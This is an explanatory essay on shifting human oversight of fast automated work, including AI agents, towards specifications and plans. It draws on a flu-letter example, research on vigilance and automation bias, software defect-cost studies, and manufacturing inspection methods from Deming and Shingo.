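# Moving human oversight upstream when execution is automated

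## What does it mean to move human oversight upstream?

Moving human oversight upstream means directing more of the available human attention to the instructions, data and plans an automated system will rely on, before execution starts, and less to its individual outputs. Oversight here is the work people do to start the system, check what it does and correct it. Much of that work happens late, as when an inspector examines finished parts or a programmer reads a colleague's code shortly before it joins the product. Late checking works well enough while people can inspect output about as fast as others produce it. Once a machine produces output faster than people can check it, that output goes out unread, and a mistake in the machine's instructions is repeated in item after item until somebody notices.

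### Five places to put a check

Most automated jobs pass through five stages. Someone has a goal and turns it into a specification, a model or a list. A plan then sets out how to do the work, a machine executes the plan, and results follow. A specification states what the work must achieve and avoid, in prose, tests, rules or formal logic. For example, a medical practice might have the goal of inviting patients for a flu vaccination and use software to write and send the letters.

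| Stage | At the medical practice | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Protect the patients whom flu would harm most | Is this the right aim for the autumn? |
| Specification, model or list | The rule "everyone aged 65 or over", and the 2,000 names it draws from the patient register | Does the rule pick out the right people, and is the register up to date? |
| Plan | Send every letter on Monday, each with an appointment in the next fortnight | Can the nurses see that many people in two weeks? |
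| Execution | The software fills in and sends each letter | Is this letter correct? |
| Result | Letters arrive, and patients come or stay away | Who came, who complained, who is missing? |

An upstream check takes place at any of the first three stages, before execution starts, and reviews what execution will rely on. A downstream check takes place during or after execution and reviews individual actions, outputs or results. The same stages describe the work of an AI agent, which is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in many steps using tools, with little human input between steps. In plan review, at the third stage, a person reads the agent's proposed plan and accepts, changes or rejects it before the agent acts. In action approval, at the fourth stage, a person accepts or refuses a single step that the agent is about to take. The stages are less separate in practice than in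 the table, because an agent may change its plan partway through the work, and the earlier plan review doesn't cover those changes.

### Work can match its specification and still be wrong

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that the work matches its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification matches what is wanted and what is true in the world. NASA's systems engineering guidance describes product verification as proof that an end product conforms to its requirements. The IEEE (2004) software standard covers both conformance to requirements and whether the software satisfies its intended use. The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the distinction its best-known form in 1984, as two questions repeated in *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?"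 for validation.

Suppose nobody at the practice has updated the register for two years. A clerk checks 200 letters against the list and finds no errors, so the work passes verification. But some of the letters go to patients who have died or moved away, and a forty-year-old with severe asthma, whom flu could put in hospital, gets no letter because the rule selects patients only by age. Checking all 2,000 letters would not reveal either mistake, since every letter matches the list. Somebody has to check whether the list is still accurate and whether the rule serves its goal, which requires knowledge that the letters do not contain.

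Verification and validation can each happen early or late. A person can verify upstream by checking that the plan follows the rule, and the practice may well discover its validation failure downstream, when the post office returns the envelopes and it is too late to stop the letters.

### The supervisor's job

Engineers called this kind of human work "supervisory control" long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was thinking of systems such as undersea robots, whose operators could store a series of commands and leave the robot's arm to carry them out. In these systems, one computer communicates with the operator in something close to human language,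 while others run the task, often at the far end of a slow or low-bandwidth communication link.

*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, teaching the machine by giving it commands, monitoring execution, discovering when the machine has failed or finished, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience. Planning and teaching are upstream of execution, while monitoring, discovering and intervening are downstream. Learning carries the results back into the next specification. On this account, moving oversight upstream changes how supervisors divide their effort among the six functions but does not eliminate any of them.

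A calculation in the same paper bears on validation. Sheridan measured the knowledge in a model, whether a person or a computer holds it, by how far the model narrows down the possibilities. A model that picks one state out of sixteen with complete certainty holds log₂ 16 = 4 bits of knowledge, even if it picks the wrong state. He therefore needed a second measure, calibration, for how well a model corresponds to reality or to somebody else's model. Precision in a specification is easy to see and easy to mistake for accuracy. The practice's register scores high on knowledge, because it has an exact address for every patient, but low on calibration.

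### Why people supervise fast automation badly

The first obstacle is that software can act faster than people can check its work. A clerk who gives each letter half a minute needs almost seventeen hours for all 2,000, and the software may send them in a few minutes. Software engineers already complain about this gap daily. One engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing an AI-assisted implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. Figures from OpenAI point in the same direction. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team there, initially three engineers, whose agents produced about a million lines of code in five months. The code arrived in roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can examine before merging them), at 3.5 per engineer per day. To review it all, each engineer would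 have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day, and Lopopolo reports that human capacity for quality checking became the bottleneck.

Faster readers would not remove the difficulty, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), when the automation ran chemical plants and flight decks. She argued that designers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the same operator to monitor it. If designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer will make them more quickly than a person, take more dimensions into account and apply the criteria more exactly, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge at "some meta-level" whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no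 good basis for that verdict either, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible.

Her other ironies concern the effects of automation on the operator. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for a year may perform like a beginner when taking over, usually when something unusual has gone wrong. Manual operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant, but an operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this. Moving the check is only one possible response to a fast machine, and Bainbridge proposed others. Where people must follow the details of a computer's decisions, she wanted the computer to use methods and work at a rate they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted reliable automatic responses. If engineers could not supply them and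 the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

Bainbridge argues strongly against relying on a person who watches a screen, so her paper is easy to cite in support of upstream review. But she also criticizes upstream work that is done badly. She writes that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she concedes that the people who held data on this were reluctant to publish it. She also points out that designers leave operators with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate.

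#### Loss of attention

Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth's observers missed more visual and auditory signals as time went on, and the decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it.

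Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines. Tired observers may become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, demand stronger evidence before they report one, or stop looking for a while. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count the decline among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cautions that it does not always appear and may show more clearly in groups than in individuals. Watching a clock hand for an occasional double step is also a much simpler task than reading code or letters. The half-hour figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a reviewer's shift should be, but the research gives managers good reason to doubt that urging monitors to pay attention will keep them alert.

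#### Undue trust

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. About a third of the studies were from healthcare.

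The clearest of these experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the design strong but points out that the researchers simulated the AI, so the percentages should not be applied directly to hospital practice. The more useful findings are that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy and that they did so even among experts.

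The evidence is mixed. Romeo and Conti also describe studies that found no automation bias, in which people mostly followed advice that fit their existing beliefs. In one study they review, on staff selection, warning people that the AI might err made them check more thoroughly, whereas stressing their responsibility made no significant difference. Romeo and Conti also cite earlier work in which undue trust grew as checking became harder, which suggests that people may not look most carefully where outputs are most complex.

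When an AI system drafts the specification or proposes the plan before execution, the person reviewing it is again reading machine advice and may defer to it for the same reasons.

### The proposal in software, and the objection to it

Ankit Jain makes the bluntest call to review intent instead of code in *How to Kill the Code Review*. Jain runs Aviator, a company that sells tools to engineering teams, so he has a commercial interest. He cites data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams, which showed that those with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. He proposes "to move the human checkpoint upstream", and says people should review specifications, plans, constraints and acceptance criteria (the conditions that finished work must meet) instead of 500-line changes. The reviewer would ask whether the team is solving the right problem under the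 right constraints, rather than whether the code is correct. In engineers' terms, people would concentrate on validation and leave most verification to machines.

Jain combines early review with other safeguards. He wants automated tests that people define before any code exists, narrow limits on which files an agent may touch, and automatic referral to a human whenever a change affects login logic, database structure or outside software. He also wants a second agent to check the first one's work. This is in tension with his own remark that an AI reviewer brings "the same blind spots", since separating the two roles does not by itself give the second agent different ones. A reader commenting on the essay raises the more basic difficulty that a full specification may be harder to write than the code, because ordinary words are ambiguous in ways that programming languages are not.

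*AfterVibe* (2026) proposes that people inspect short, readable statements of intent, and shows that software can recover these statements from a developer's conversations with the AI that wrote the code. The paper leaves to future work whether reviewers will adopt the statements and how useful they would be. At OpenAI, Lopopolo describes the division of labour as "Humans steer. Agents execute." Engineers on that team may read pull requests but don't have to. They set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes. Lopopolo warns that the agents' ability to build a feature from start to finish depends heavily on how the team built its code base and tools, and that others should not assume it will carry over without similar investment.

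In an essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly, developers shift their focus from the middle of the process to "the beginning and the end", and revise the specification whenever verification fails. Moving oversight upstream is thus less radical than it sounds, because its advocates mostly still have a person check the results. They stop reading each individual change and depend much more on the specification instead. An engineer in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* says that a weak specification now leads directly to weak code, because a language model does not object to it as an experienced colleague would.

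Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people must judge an agent's actions during execution, because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. They add that current systems wear down the skills this requires, and they want developers to design for the overseer's attention as seriously as for the agent's capability.

Evidence from software alone cannot settle the disagreement, because developers have not used agents for long and many of the people reporting on them sell or build the tools. Manufacturing, military targeting, continuous software deployment and AI agent pipelines automated execution at different times and left different kinds of evidence. Factories have long records of defects and inspections. Military targeting has inquiries into particular strikes, which are few but detailed about who checked what. Continuous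 deployment, in which teams release software changes many times a day, has surveys of engineering teams and public accounts of failures. AI agents, the most recent of the four, have experiments and usage logs, most of them only a year or two old.

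## Why do upstream errors cost more when execution is fast?

People usually give one of two reasons for catching upstream errors early, and often conflate them. The first is that when a machine works fast, a mistake in its instructions spoils more results before anybody can stop it. The second is that an error takes more work to fix the longer it stays in the system. At the medical practice, a clerk can correct a patient's address in the register in about two minutes, whether in September before the letters go out or in November afterwards, but by November the patient may have missed the vaccination.

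In *An Ounce of Prevention*, the software author Steve McConnell (2001) moves within a few lines from the cost of correcting errors to the damage they cause. He reports that requirements defects found in the field could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct as defects fixed close to where they arose. He then adds that in the worst cases "the sky is the limit", and turns to the US space programme. But when software fails on a space mission, the loss comes from the damage, and the cost of correcting the code is separate and usually much smaller. The distinction matters because the evidence on repair costs is weak and disputed, while the argument about damage is mostly arithmetic.

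### How exposure grows with speed

Exposure is the number of executions that an error affects before somebody stops it. Suppose a machine produces *n* bad results before anyone notices. Noticing does not stop the machine, since somebody still has to work out what is wrong, reach a person with the authority to halt the work, and halt it. If that takes *L* hours and the machine carries on at *r* executions an hour, it adds another *rL* bad results. Total exposure is therefore

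E = n + rL

If a regional health service sent letters like the practice's all year round, its staff might notice a mistake after 30 bad letters and need two hours to stop the software. At 10 letters an hour, exposure would be 30 + (10 × 2) = 50 bad letters. At 1,000 an hour, it would be 30 + (1,000 × 2) = 2,030. More than 98% of the bad letters in the fast case would go out after staff noticed the mistake, compared with 40% in the slow case. To limit the fast software to 50 bad letters, staff would have to stop it within 72 seconds of noticing.

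The formula simplifies in two ways. It treats every execution after the moment of noticing as bad, whereas a mistaken rule may spoil only some of them. If it spoils one letter in ten, the fast software sends 230 bad letters instead of 2,030. The formula also holds *n* fixed, which understates the exposure of fast machines. Thirty bad letters take three hours to send at the slow rate and under two minutes at the fast one, which is too soon for any letter to be returned. If the first warning arrives a fixed time *D* after the mistake begins, then n = rD and E = r(D + L), so exposure rises in direct proportion to speed. With a warning after eight hours, the slow software sends 100 bad letters and the fast software 10,000. Only the size of the job limits the total, and the practice, with 2,000 names on its list, would have sent every letter long before the first complaint.

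Managers can reduce each term. Staged release, in which a team first tries a change on a small part of the system, lowers *r* while a mistake may still be undiscovered. Rehearsing how to halt the machine shortens *L*. An upstream check that catches the mistake reduces exposure to zero.

### One shared mistake or many separate slips

This reasoning applies to common-cause errors, in which one upstream mistake makes many executions fail in the same way. Independent errors behave differently, even when they are equally frequent on average. For example, two offices each send letters in batches of 2,000. In the first, the printer smudges addresses at random, so each letter has a separate 1% chance of going astray. In the second, the printing is perfect, but in one batch out of a hundred a clerk loads the wrong list and all 2,000 letters go to the wrong people.

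| | Smudged addresses | Wrong list |
|---|---|---|
| Average bad letters per batch | 20 | 20 |
| What happens in practice | About 11 to 29 in most batches | None in 99 batches, 2,000 in the other |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 199 |
| What one correction saves | One letter | Every letter not yet sent |

For a batch of *N* letters and an average error rate *p*, the standard deviation of the number of faulty letters is √(Np(1 − p)) for the smudges and N√(p(1 − p)) for the wrong list. The second figure is √N times the first, so the gap widens with larger batches. The two offices would do equal harm in the long run if the harm from each letter simply added up. In most organisations it doesn't, because a receptionist can telephone 20 patients in a morning but not 2,000.

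The two kinds of error also need different checks. Confirming which list the clerk loaded takes the same few minutes for 200 letters as for 200,000, so the check becomes more useful as the job grows. It won't catch smudges, because they don't come from the list.

But a common-cause error can be very easy to catch downstream. If the wrong list belongs to a dental surgery, the first letter anyone opens will reveal the problem, so reading a small sample would be enough. Upstream review is hardest to replace when each output looks right on its own, as the flu letters did.

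### Actions that nobody can undo

When people can reverse a bad result, exposure is the work and money needed to repair it. An administrator might restore 2,030 overwritten database entries from a backup with one command, but recovering 2,030 payments sent to the wrong accounts means approaching the recipients or their banks, and some of the money will never come back.

When actions are irreversible, halting the machine protects only the results still to come. Even if staff could stop it the instant they noticed a mistake, so that *L* was zero, they would still lose the first *n* results. To prevent those losses, somebody has to check beforehand, either upstream or by approving each action just before the machine takes it. At 1,000 actions an hour, one person approving every action would have 3.6 seconds for each.

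### How much one person can read

Downstream review also covers a smaller share of the output as the machine speeds up. A person who spends five minutes on each output reads 96 in an eight-hour day. If the machine makes 10 an hour, or 80 a day, the reviewer can read them all. At 2,000 a day, the same reviewer reads 4.8% of them, and reading the rest would take another 20 people.

Even 96 outputs a day is optimistic. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) discusses detailed work records from software projects whose teams inspected one another's work. William Nichols, who coached such teams, recommends inspecting no more than about four pages or 200 lines of code an hour, in sittings of at most 60 to 90 minutes. He found design and inspection so demanding that a couple of hours a day might be the most a person could manage. In two hours, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each output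 can check 24, or 1.2% of 2,000. His limits come from coaching experience with code and technical documents. A form letter is easier to read, but few jobs would allow eight hours of careful checking a day.

Reviewing only a small share of the output does the most harm when errors are independent. If 20 of 2,000 letters are smudged, a reviewer who reads 96 at random and spots every smudge in them will find about one smudged letter on average, and the other 19 will be sent.

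### Boehm's curve

Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that software errors became far more expensive to correct as a project went on. A chart in his book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) made the idea famous. It plots the relative cost of correcting an error against the phase in which the team finds it, and for large projects the cost rises about a hundredfold. The data came from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and TRW, an American defence contractor.

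The reasoning behind the curve is plausible. McConnell explains that changing one sentence in a requirements document can force a team to change hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of user documentation. If the team finds the error before writing the code, it only has to change the sentence.

Boehm later qualified the hundredfold figure. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) write that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, and explain that they added "often" deliberately. For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio nearer five to one. They also found that good architecture could reduce the ratio considerably even in large critical systems, by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules.

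Other writers were less careful. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, traced the origin of a popular "100x" chart credited to the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. According to a summary on Slashdot, the institute was an internal training programme, and the chart came from course notes and had no available data to support it. In *Diseased disciplines*, Bossavit describes a study whose author had not accurately recorded how long repairs took and filled the gap with averages from other studies. Such borrowing makes one set of numbers look like several independent confirmations. Bossavit also criticised the studies that Boehm himself relied on. TechWell (2013) reports that one of them found a two-to-one ratio in the opposite direction.

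### A test on 171 projects

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested the claim on 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014. The projects came from 45 organisations in six countries and included banking systems, medical devices and aviation software. All the teams used the Team Software Process, which has developers log their working time by the minute and record every defect, along with the phases in which it arose and was removed. Coaches checked the logs before submitting them.

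For each review, inspection or test, the researchers divided the time the team spent by the number of defects it dealt with. The time per defect therefore includes a share of the meetings and test runs needed to find it, as well as the time spent changing the code. They then grouped defects by the phase in which they arose and compared the time taken to remove them at different points. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant at 99% confidence and not trivially small.

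| Where the defect arose | Median minutes when removed in first review | In integration test | In system test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The only significant difference in the whole analysis was for mistakes from the planning phase, which took 24 minutes each in unit testing (tests of single components) and 8 in requirements review. Even at the 90th percentile, the time per requirements defect rose only threefold, from 42 minutes in the first review to 126 in system testing, whereas the older literature had led people to expect a factor of 37 to 250.

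Wilson (2021) accepts the study's result in a review also titled *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*. He had taught Boehm's curve for more than twenty years and concluded that "it ain't so."

But a small rise would be hard to see in these data because repair times varied so much. For requirements defects removed in system testing, the median was 24 minutes, and the middle half of the values spanned 108 minutes. Menzies and colleagues were also looking for a large effect. They counted delayed issues as "very much" harder to resolve only if the repair time in a late phase exceeded the total for all earlier phases. The study is good evidence against a hundredfold increase before delivery, but most of the medians in the table do drift upwards, so it is weak evidence that delay has no effect on repair time.

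They offer five possible explanations, all of which they regard as untested:

- The effect may be a relic of the punch-card era, when changing a program was slow.
- It may come and go between projects, since they found almost as many papers against it as for it.
- It may occur only in very large systems.
- Modern methods may prevent it by encouraging teams to revise earlier work.
- Modern tools may prevent it by making large reorganisations of code easier.

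#### Can the result be generalised?

Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, objects in his newsletter Computer Things (2021) that every project used the same heavyweight process. Team Software Process developers review their own work against a checklist and then have colleagues inspect it, and the 171 teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began. The objection has force because this upstream review may be part of the reason late repairs were easy. Two of the study's four authors also worked for the institute that developed the process, as Menzies and colleagues disclose. They argue that the process mainly monitors projects rather than transforming them, but they do not claim that their findings hold for teams that work in other ways.

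The projects were also small, with a median team of six people and a median duration of 61 days. Among projects with size data, the median was about 4,200 lines of new or changed code. Boehm had already found a flatter curve for small projects, so the results conflict less with his account than with other people's versions of it.

A more serious gap for automation is that the data from Menzies and colleagues stop at delivery. Boehm and Basili's hundredfold figure is for problems fixed after delivery, when a faulty program may be running on thousands of machines. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier papers also reported steep increases before delivery, and that their own data showed none. That is a fair answer to Boehm's curve as he drew it, but it doesn't test the cost of repairs after delivery.

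They also did not separate severe defects from minor ones. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation, and when a team fixed several defects in one session, each was assigned the same average time, which could hide a very difficult repair among easy ones. Wayne tentatively believes that a few design errors take much more effort to fix. He cites Dewayne Perry, who found that the bugs taking six days or more to fix included unwanted interactions between features and unacceptable performance across a whole system. Such problems are easier to catch in requirements and models than in finished code. Wayne's view is compatible with a flat median, because most bugs could take about the same effort whenever a team finds them while a few take far more.

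Another analysis did find that later detection meant longer repairs. Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), a blog post by the same Derek Jones who discussed the inspection records with Nichols, plots repair times for 7,000 defects in one safety-critical project. Repair time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and detecting it. On that model, a defect found four phases late takes twice as long to fix as one found one phase late, and a defect found nine phases late takes three times as long. The data cover only one project, also run under the Team Software Process, and Jones had to assume that all neighbouring phases were equally far apart. He also points out that detecting mistakes early takes effort of its own. People who will not read a requirements document may be willing to try a running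 program, and some coding mistakes appear only when a team joins the parts together.

Delay therefore probably raises repair costs somewhat in ordinary projects. Nobody has good evidence for a universal factor of 100.

### What cheap repair changes

The case for upstream review of fast machines rests on the damage errors do, so it would hold even if a repair cost the same whenever it was made. The number of bad letters from the health service, 2,030, depends on the speed of the software and the two hours needed to stop it, not on how long it takes to correct the rule. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, which correcting the software afterwards could not bring back. Menzies and colleagues cite the loss as a case where a "small" error did enormous damage.

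The repair argument is weaker still if AI can rewrite a program in minutes. *The cost of change curve is outdated*, an essay from Mountain Goat Software, a company that trains teams in agile development, argues that acting on feedback is now "cheaper than ever", that requirements need to be revisable rather than perfect, and that settling them early makes a team more likely to build the wrong thing. The essay offers no data, but its logic is sound for work that a team can test privately and throw away. A draft web page based on a misunderstanding of what the customer wants does little harm if the customer sees it the same afternoon and a machine can rebuild it overnight. An hour watching the customer use that draft may be worth more than an hour perfecting the specification.

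Automated repair has a more limited effect on damage. It reduces the harm from bad results that software can reverse, such as overwritten records, but it cannot retrieve a letter that a patient has already opened. It shortens *L* only if the software can also halt or roll back the faulty process, because the machine keeps producing bad results while a person decides whether to stop it. It does not reduce *n*, since nobody starts a repair before noticing a problem.

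Repair software also needs a correct description of what the results should have been. If that description comes from the specification that caused the errors, the software will leave the flu letters unchanged because they match the register. If someone supplies a different but equally mistaken rule, the software will apply it to thousands of records as fast as the original process did. The instructions for a mass repair therefore need their own upstream check.

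## What did manufacturing learn about checking at the source and at the end?

Manufacturers often used to make a batch of goods, then have inspectors pick out the defective items for workers to repair or scrap. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, who taught quality control to Japanese engineers and managers from 1950, described the practice as "you burn the toast, I'll scrape". The third of his 14 points for managers, quoted in Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*, begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." Deming wanted managers to improve the process until it produced few defective items.

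### How much inspectors miss

People are not very good at final inspection, which is one reason to distrust it. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) puts the error rate for most inspection tasks at 20% to 30%. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks come close to one error in a thousand. Inspectors pass defective parts much more often than they reject good ones. The engineers who design a product often write its inspection procedure too, and the paper criticizes them for assuming that inspectors will be 100% accurate.

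Accuracy varies widely around this average, depending on the type of defect. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), which reviews research since the 1950s, reports that no defect is caught by every inspector. In See's own experiment at US nuclear weapons sites, working inspectors examined 100 small foil tabs from safety-critical components, spending about a minute on each. In the preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others.

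A second inspector helps less than one might expect. If two inspectors miss defects independently and each catches 75%, together they will catch about 94%. But if each catches only 10% of some hard-to-see defect, together they will catch 19%. Several inspections also dilute responsibility because each inspector can count on the others, according to *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (Baudin, 2012).

As factories improved, inspection by eye became even less useful. Some production lines now make about one defective part in a million. An inspector who examined one part a minute for eight hours a day would encounter a defect roughly once in eight years. See and colleagues consider human detection ineffective at such rates and recommend looking instead for the conditions that come before a defect.

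### One panel, three kinds of inspection

Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who worked at Toyota, distinguished three kinds of inspection by what people do with the result. The differences are clear in a General Motors example that Grout and Downs's *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC* takes from a company account. A machine welded nuts onto a sheet-metal panel so that workers could later bolt other parts to it. A feeder delivered the nuts underneath the panel, where the operator couldn't see them. If the feeder jammed, the machine still ran its cycle and produced a panel with no nut. Sometimes nobody noticed until the car had been welded together and a worker tried to bolt a part to the panel.

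Judgment inspection separates good products from bad ones. At General Motors, an inspector would check the finished panels and set aside any without a nut. This might prevent an expensive car repair, but the feeder would stay jammed and the machine would keep making bad panels. Shingo warned against relying on this method.

Informative inspection uses the result to correct the process. The worker at the next station could look for the nut before doing anything else to the panel, and tell the welding operator if it was missing. Shingo called this a successive check. He preferred a self-check, in which the operator examines the panel just welded, because the operator finds the defect sooner. Successive checks depend on having few parts waiting between stations. If 300 panels are waiting for the next worker, the feeder may have failed 300 times before anyone sees the first bad panel.

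Source inspection checks that the conditions for good work exist before the work begins. At General Motors, for example, engineers drilled a hole through the electrode that held the nut and passed an insulated wire through it. A metal nut touching the wire completed a circuit that let the machine run, so without a nut the machine stayed idle. Shingo considered source inspection the ideal kind, with self-checks and successive checks for processes that engineers did not yet understand well enough.

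Shingo's source inspection moves the check earlier and makes it easy enough to repeat for every item. This differs from reviewing a plan before a production run and then leaving the output unchecked. The wire tests for a nut before every weld, so it catches a jam on the four-hundredth panel that no reviewer could have foreseen that morning. His other two preferred methods, successive checks and self-checks, also cover every item.

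The wire also checks only that a nut is present. Somebody still has to validate the drawing that determines where the nut goes.

### Devices that catch mistakes

The wire is an example of *poka-yoke*, Japanese for mistake-proofing. A poka-yoke device either prevents a mistake or makes it obvious at a glance. In one of Shingo's early examples, workers assembling a switch with two push buttons and a spring under each sometimes forgot a spring. The solution was to have them count two springs into a small dish before starting each switch, so that a spring left in the dish showed that one was missing. Shingo's *Zero Quality Control: Source Inspection and the Poka-Yoke System* gives 112 examples of such devices, most of which cost less than $100.

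A dish works well for catching omissions because a forgotten spring remains visible in it, but it would not reveal that both springs were slightly too weak. Grout and Downs conclude that Shingo's methods are less effective than statistical methods when defects come from variation in a measurement, such as length or strength.

Toyota's word *jidoka* means designing a machine to detect a problem and stop itself. The usual example is Sakichi Toyoda's automatic loom, which stopped when a thread broke, so one weaver could look after many looms without watching each one. A machine that stops at its first fault makes about one bad item, however fast it runs.

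But a loom that detects broken threads will still weave the wrong pattern all day if somebody sets it up that way. Jidoka handles only the faults that an engineer has provided a sensor for. It also works best where stopping is safe. A weaver can take time to find out why a loom stopped, unlike Bainbridge's operators, who had to take over a process that was still running.

### Control charts

Walter Shewhart's control chart helps people decide whether a process has changed or is varying normally. A worker takes samples at regular intervals and plots a measurement, or the number of defective items, against limits calculated from earlier output. The limits usually lie three standard deviations above and below the average. Suppose 1% of parts are normally defective and each sample contains 400. The average is four defective parts per sample, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.01 × 0.99),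 or about two, so the upper limit is about ten. A sample with six defective parts needs no action, but one with twelve is a good reason to look for a change in the process.

Measurements can give an even earlier warning. See and colleagues point out that if the average diameter of a shaft has moved towards the edge of the acceptable range, more defects will follow, even if nobody has found one yet.

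In *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan*, Deming distinguishes "special causes", which disturb a process at a particular time or place, from "common causes", which affect all the output all the time, such as bad lighting or unsuitable raw material. (Common-cause errors are different, since each comes from a single upstream mistake.) He gives the example of a team of telephone interviewers who completed interviews on only 7% of their attempts. Some did better than others, but none fell outside the control limits, so the trouble lay in the system rather than in any one interviewer. Deming suggested letting the telephone ring longer, improving supervision or rewriting the questionnaire, changes that only management could make.

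The example also shows a weakness of control charts as a defence against upstream mistakes. A chart compares a process with its own past, so it may well detect that somebody loaded the wrong list on Tuesday. But if a rule has been wrong since the first day, its errors are part of the average and the chart will show a stable process.

Shingo objected instead that samples leave gaps and that, in practice, the corrections came too late. Grout and Downs agree that checking every item should bring faster feedback, but they doubt that it makes anyone act on the feedback faster. They think that depends on the workers and managers, whichever method they use.

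### Checking the first piece

In first-article inspection, an inspector examines the first piece from a new production run before allowing the run to continue. This works well for catching mistakes in setting up the machine. If an operator fits the wrong tool or enters the wrong dimension, every piece will have the same fault, so the inspector can catch the mistake on the first one, with only one part wasted and a short delay.

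Checking the first piece does little to catch a tool that wears out halfway through the run. Some factories therefore check the last piece too. If both are good, they infer that the pieces in between are probably good. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, explains that this works only if people know the order in which the parts were made. Parts that arrive in a bin from a supplier are usually no longer in that order.

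An inspector who measures the first piece against the drawing will not find an error in the drawing, but fitting the piece to the car might reveal one. The first piece would then test the specification as well as the machine.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Suppose a factory receives a steady supply of parts, some of them defective. Deming worked out when it pays to inspect them on arrival. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out his reasoning with three main quantities:

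- *p* is the share of parts that are defective.
- *k*₁ is the cost of inspecting one part.
- *k*₂ is the cost of letting one defective part through, including taking apart, repairing and retesting the product that contains it.

Inspecting every part costs *k*₁ per part. Inspecting none costs *pk*₂ per part on average, because a share *p* of the parts will each cause a loss of *k*₂. The factory also has to replace each defective part, but it pays for the replacement either way, so that cost cancels out. Inspection is cheaper when

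k₁ < pk₂, or p > k₁/k₂

If inspection costs $0.50 and a defective part that gets through costs $100, the break-even point is 0.50/100 = 0.5%.

| Share defective | Cost of inspecting all 1,000 parts | Average cost of inspecting none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500 | $100 |
| 0.5% | $500 | $500 |
| 2% | $500 | $2,000 |

If the factory inspects a share *f* of the parts, its average cost per part is *fk*₁ + (1 − *f*)*pk*₂. This changes in a straight line as *f* goes from 0 to 1, so inspecting only some of the parts, say a third, never costs less than the cheaper of inspecting all or none, which is where the name "all-or-none" comes from.

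One of Deming's examples was a company that tested every integrated circuit it put into its televisions. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, and with 60 circuits in each television, the company was wasting almost $18 per set. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking saved money if more than 0.05% of transactions contained mistakes. Because 0.1% did, the store did best to check them all.

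#### What the rule assumes

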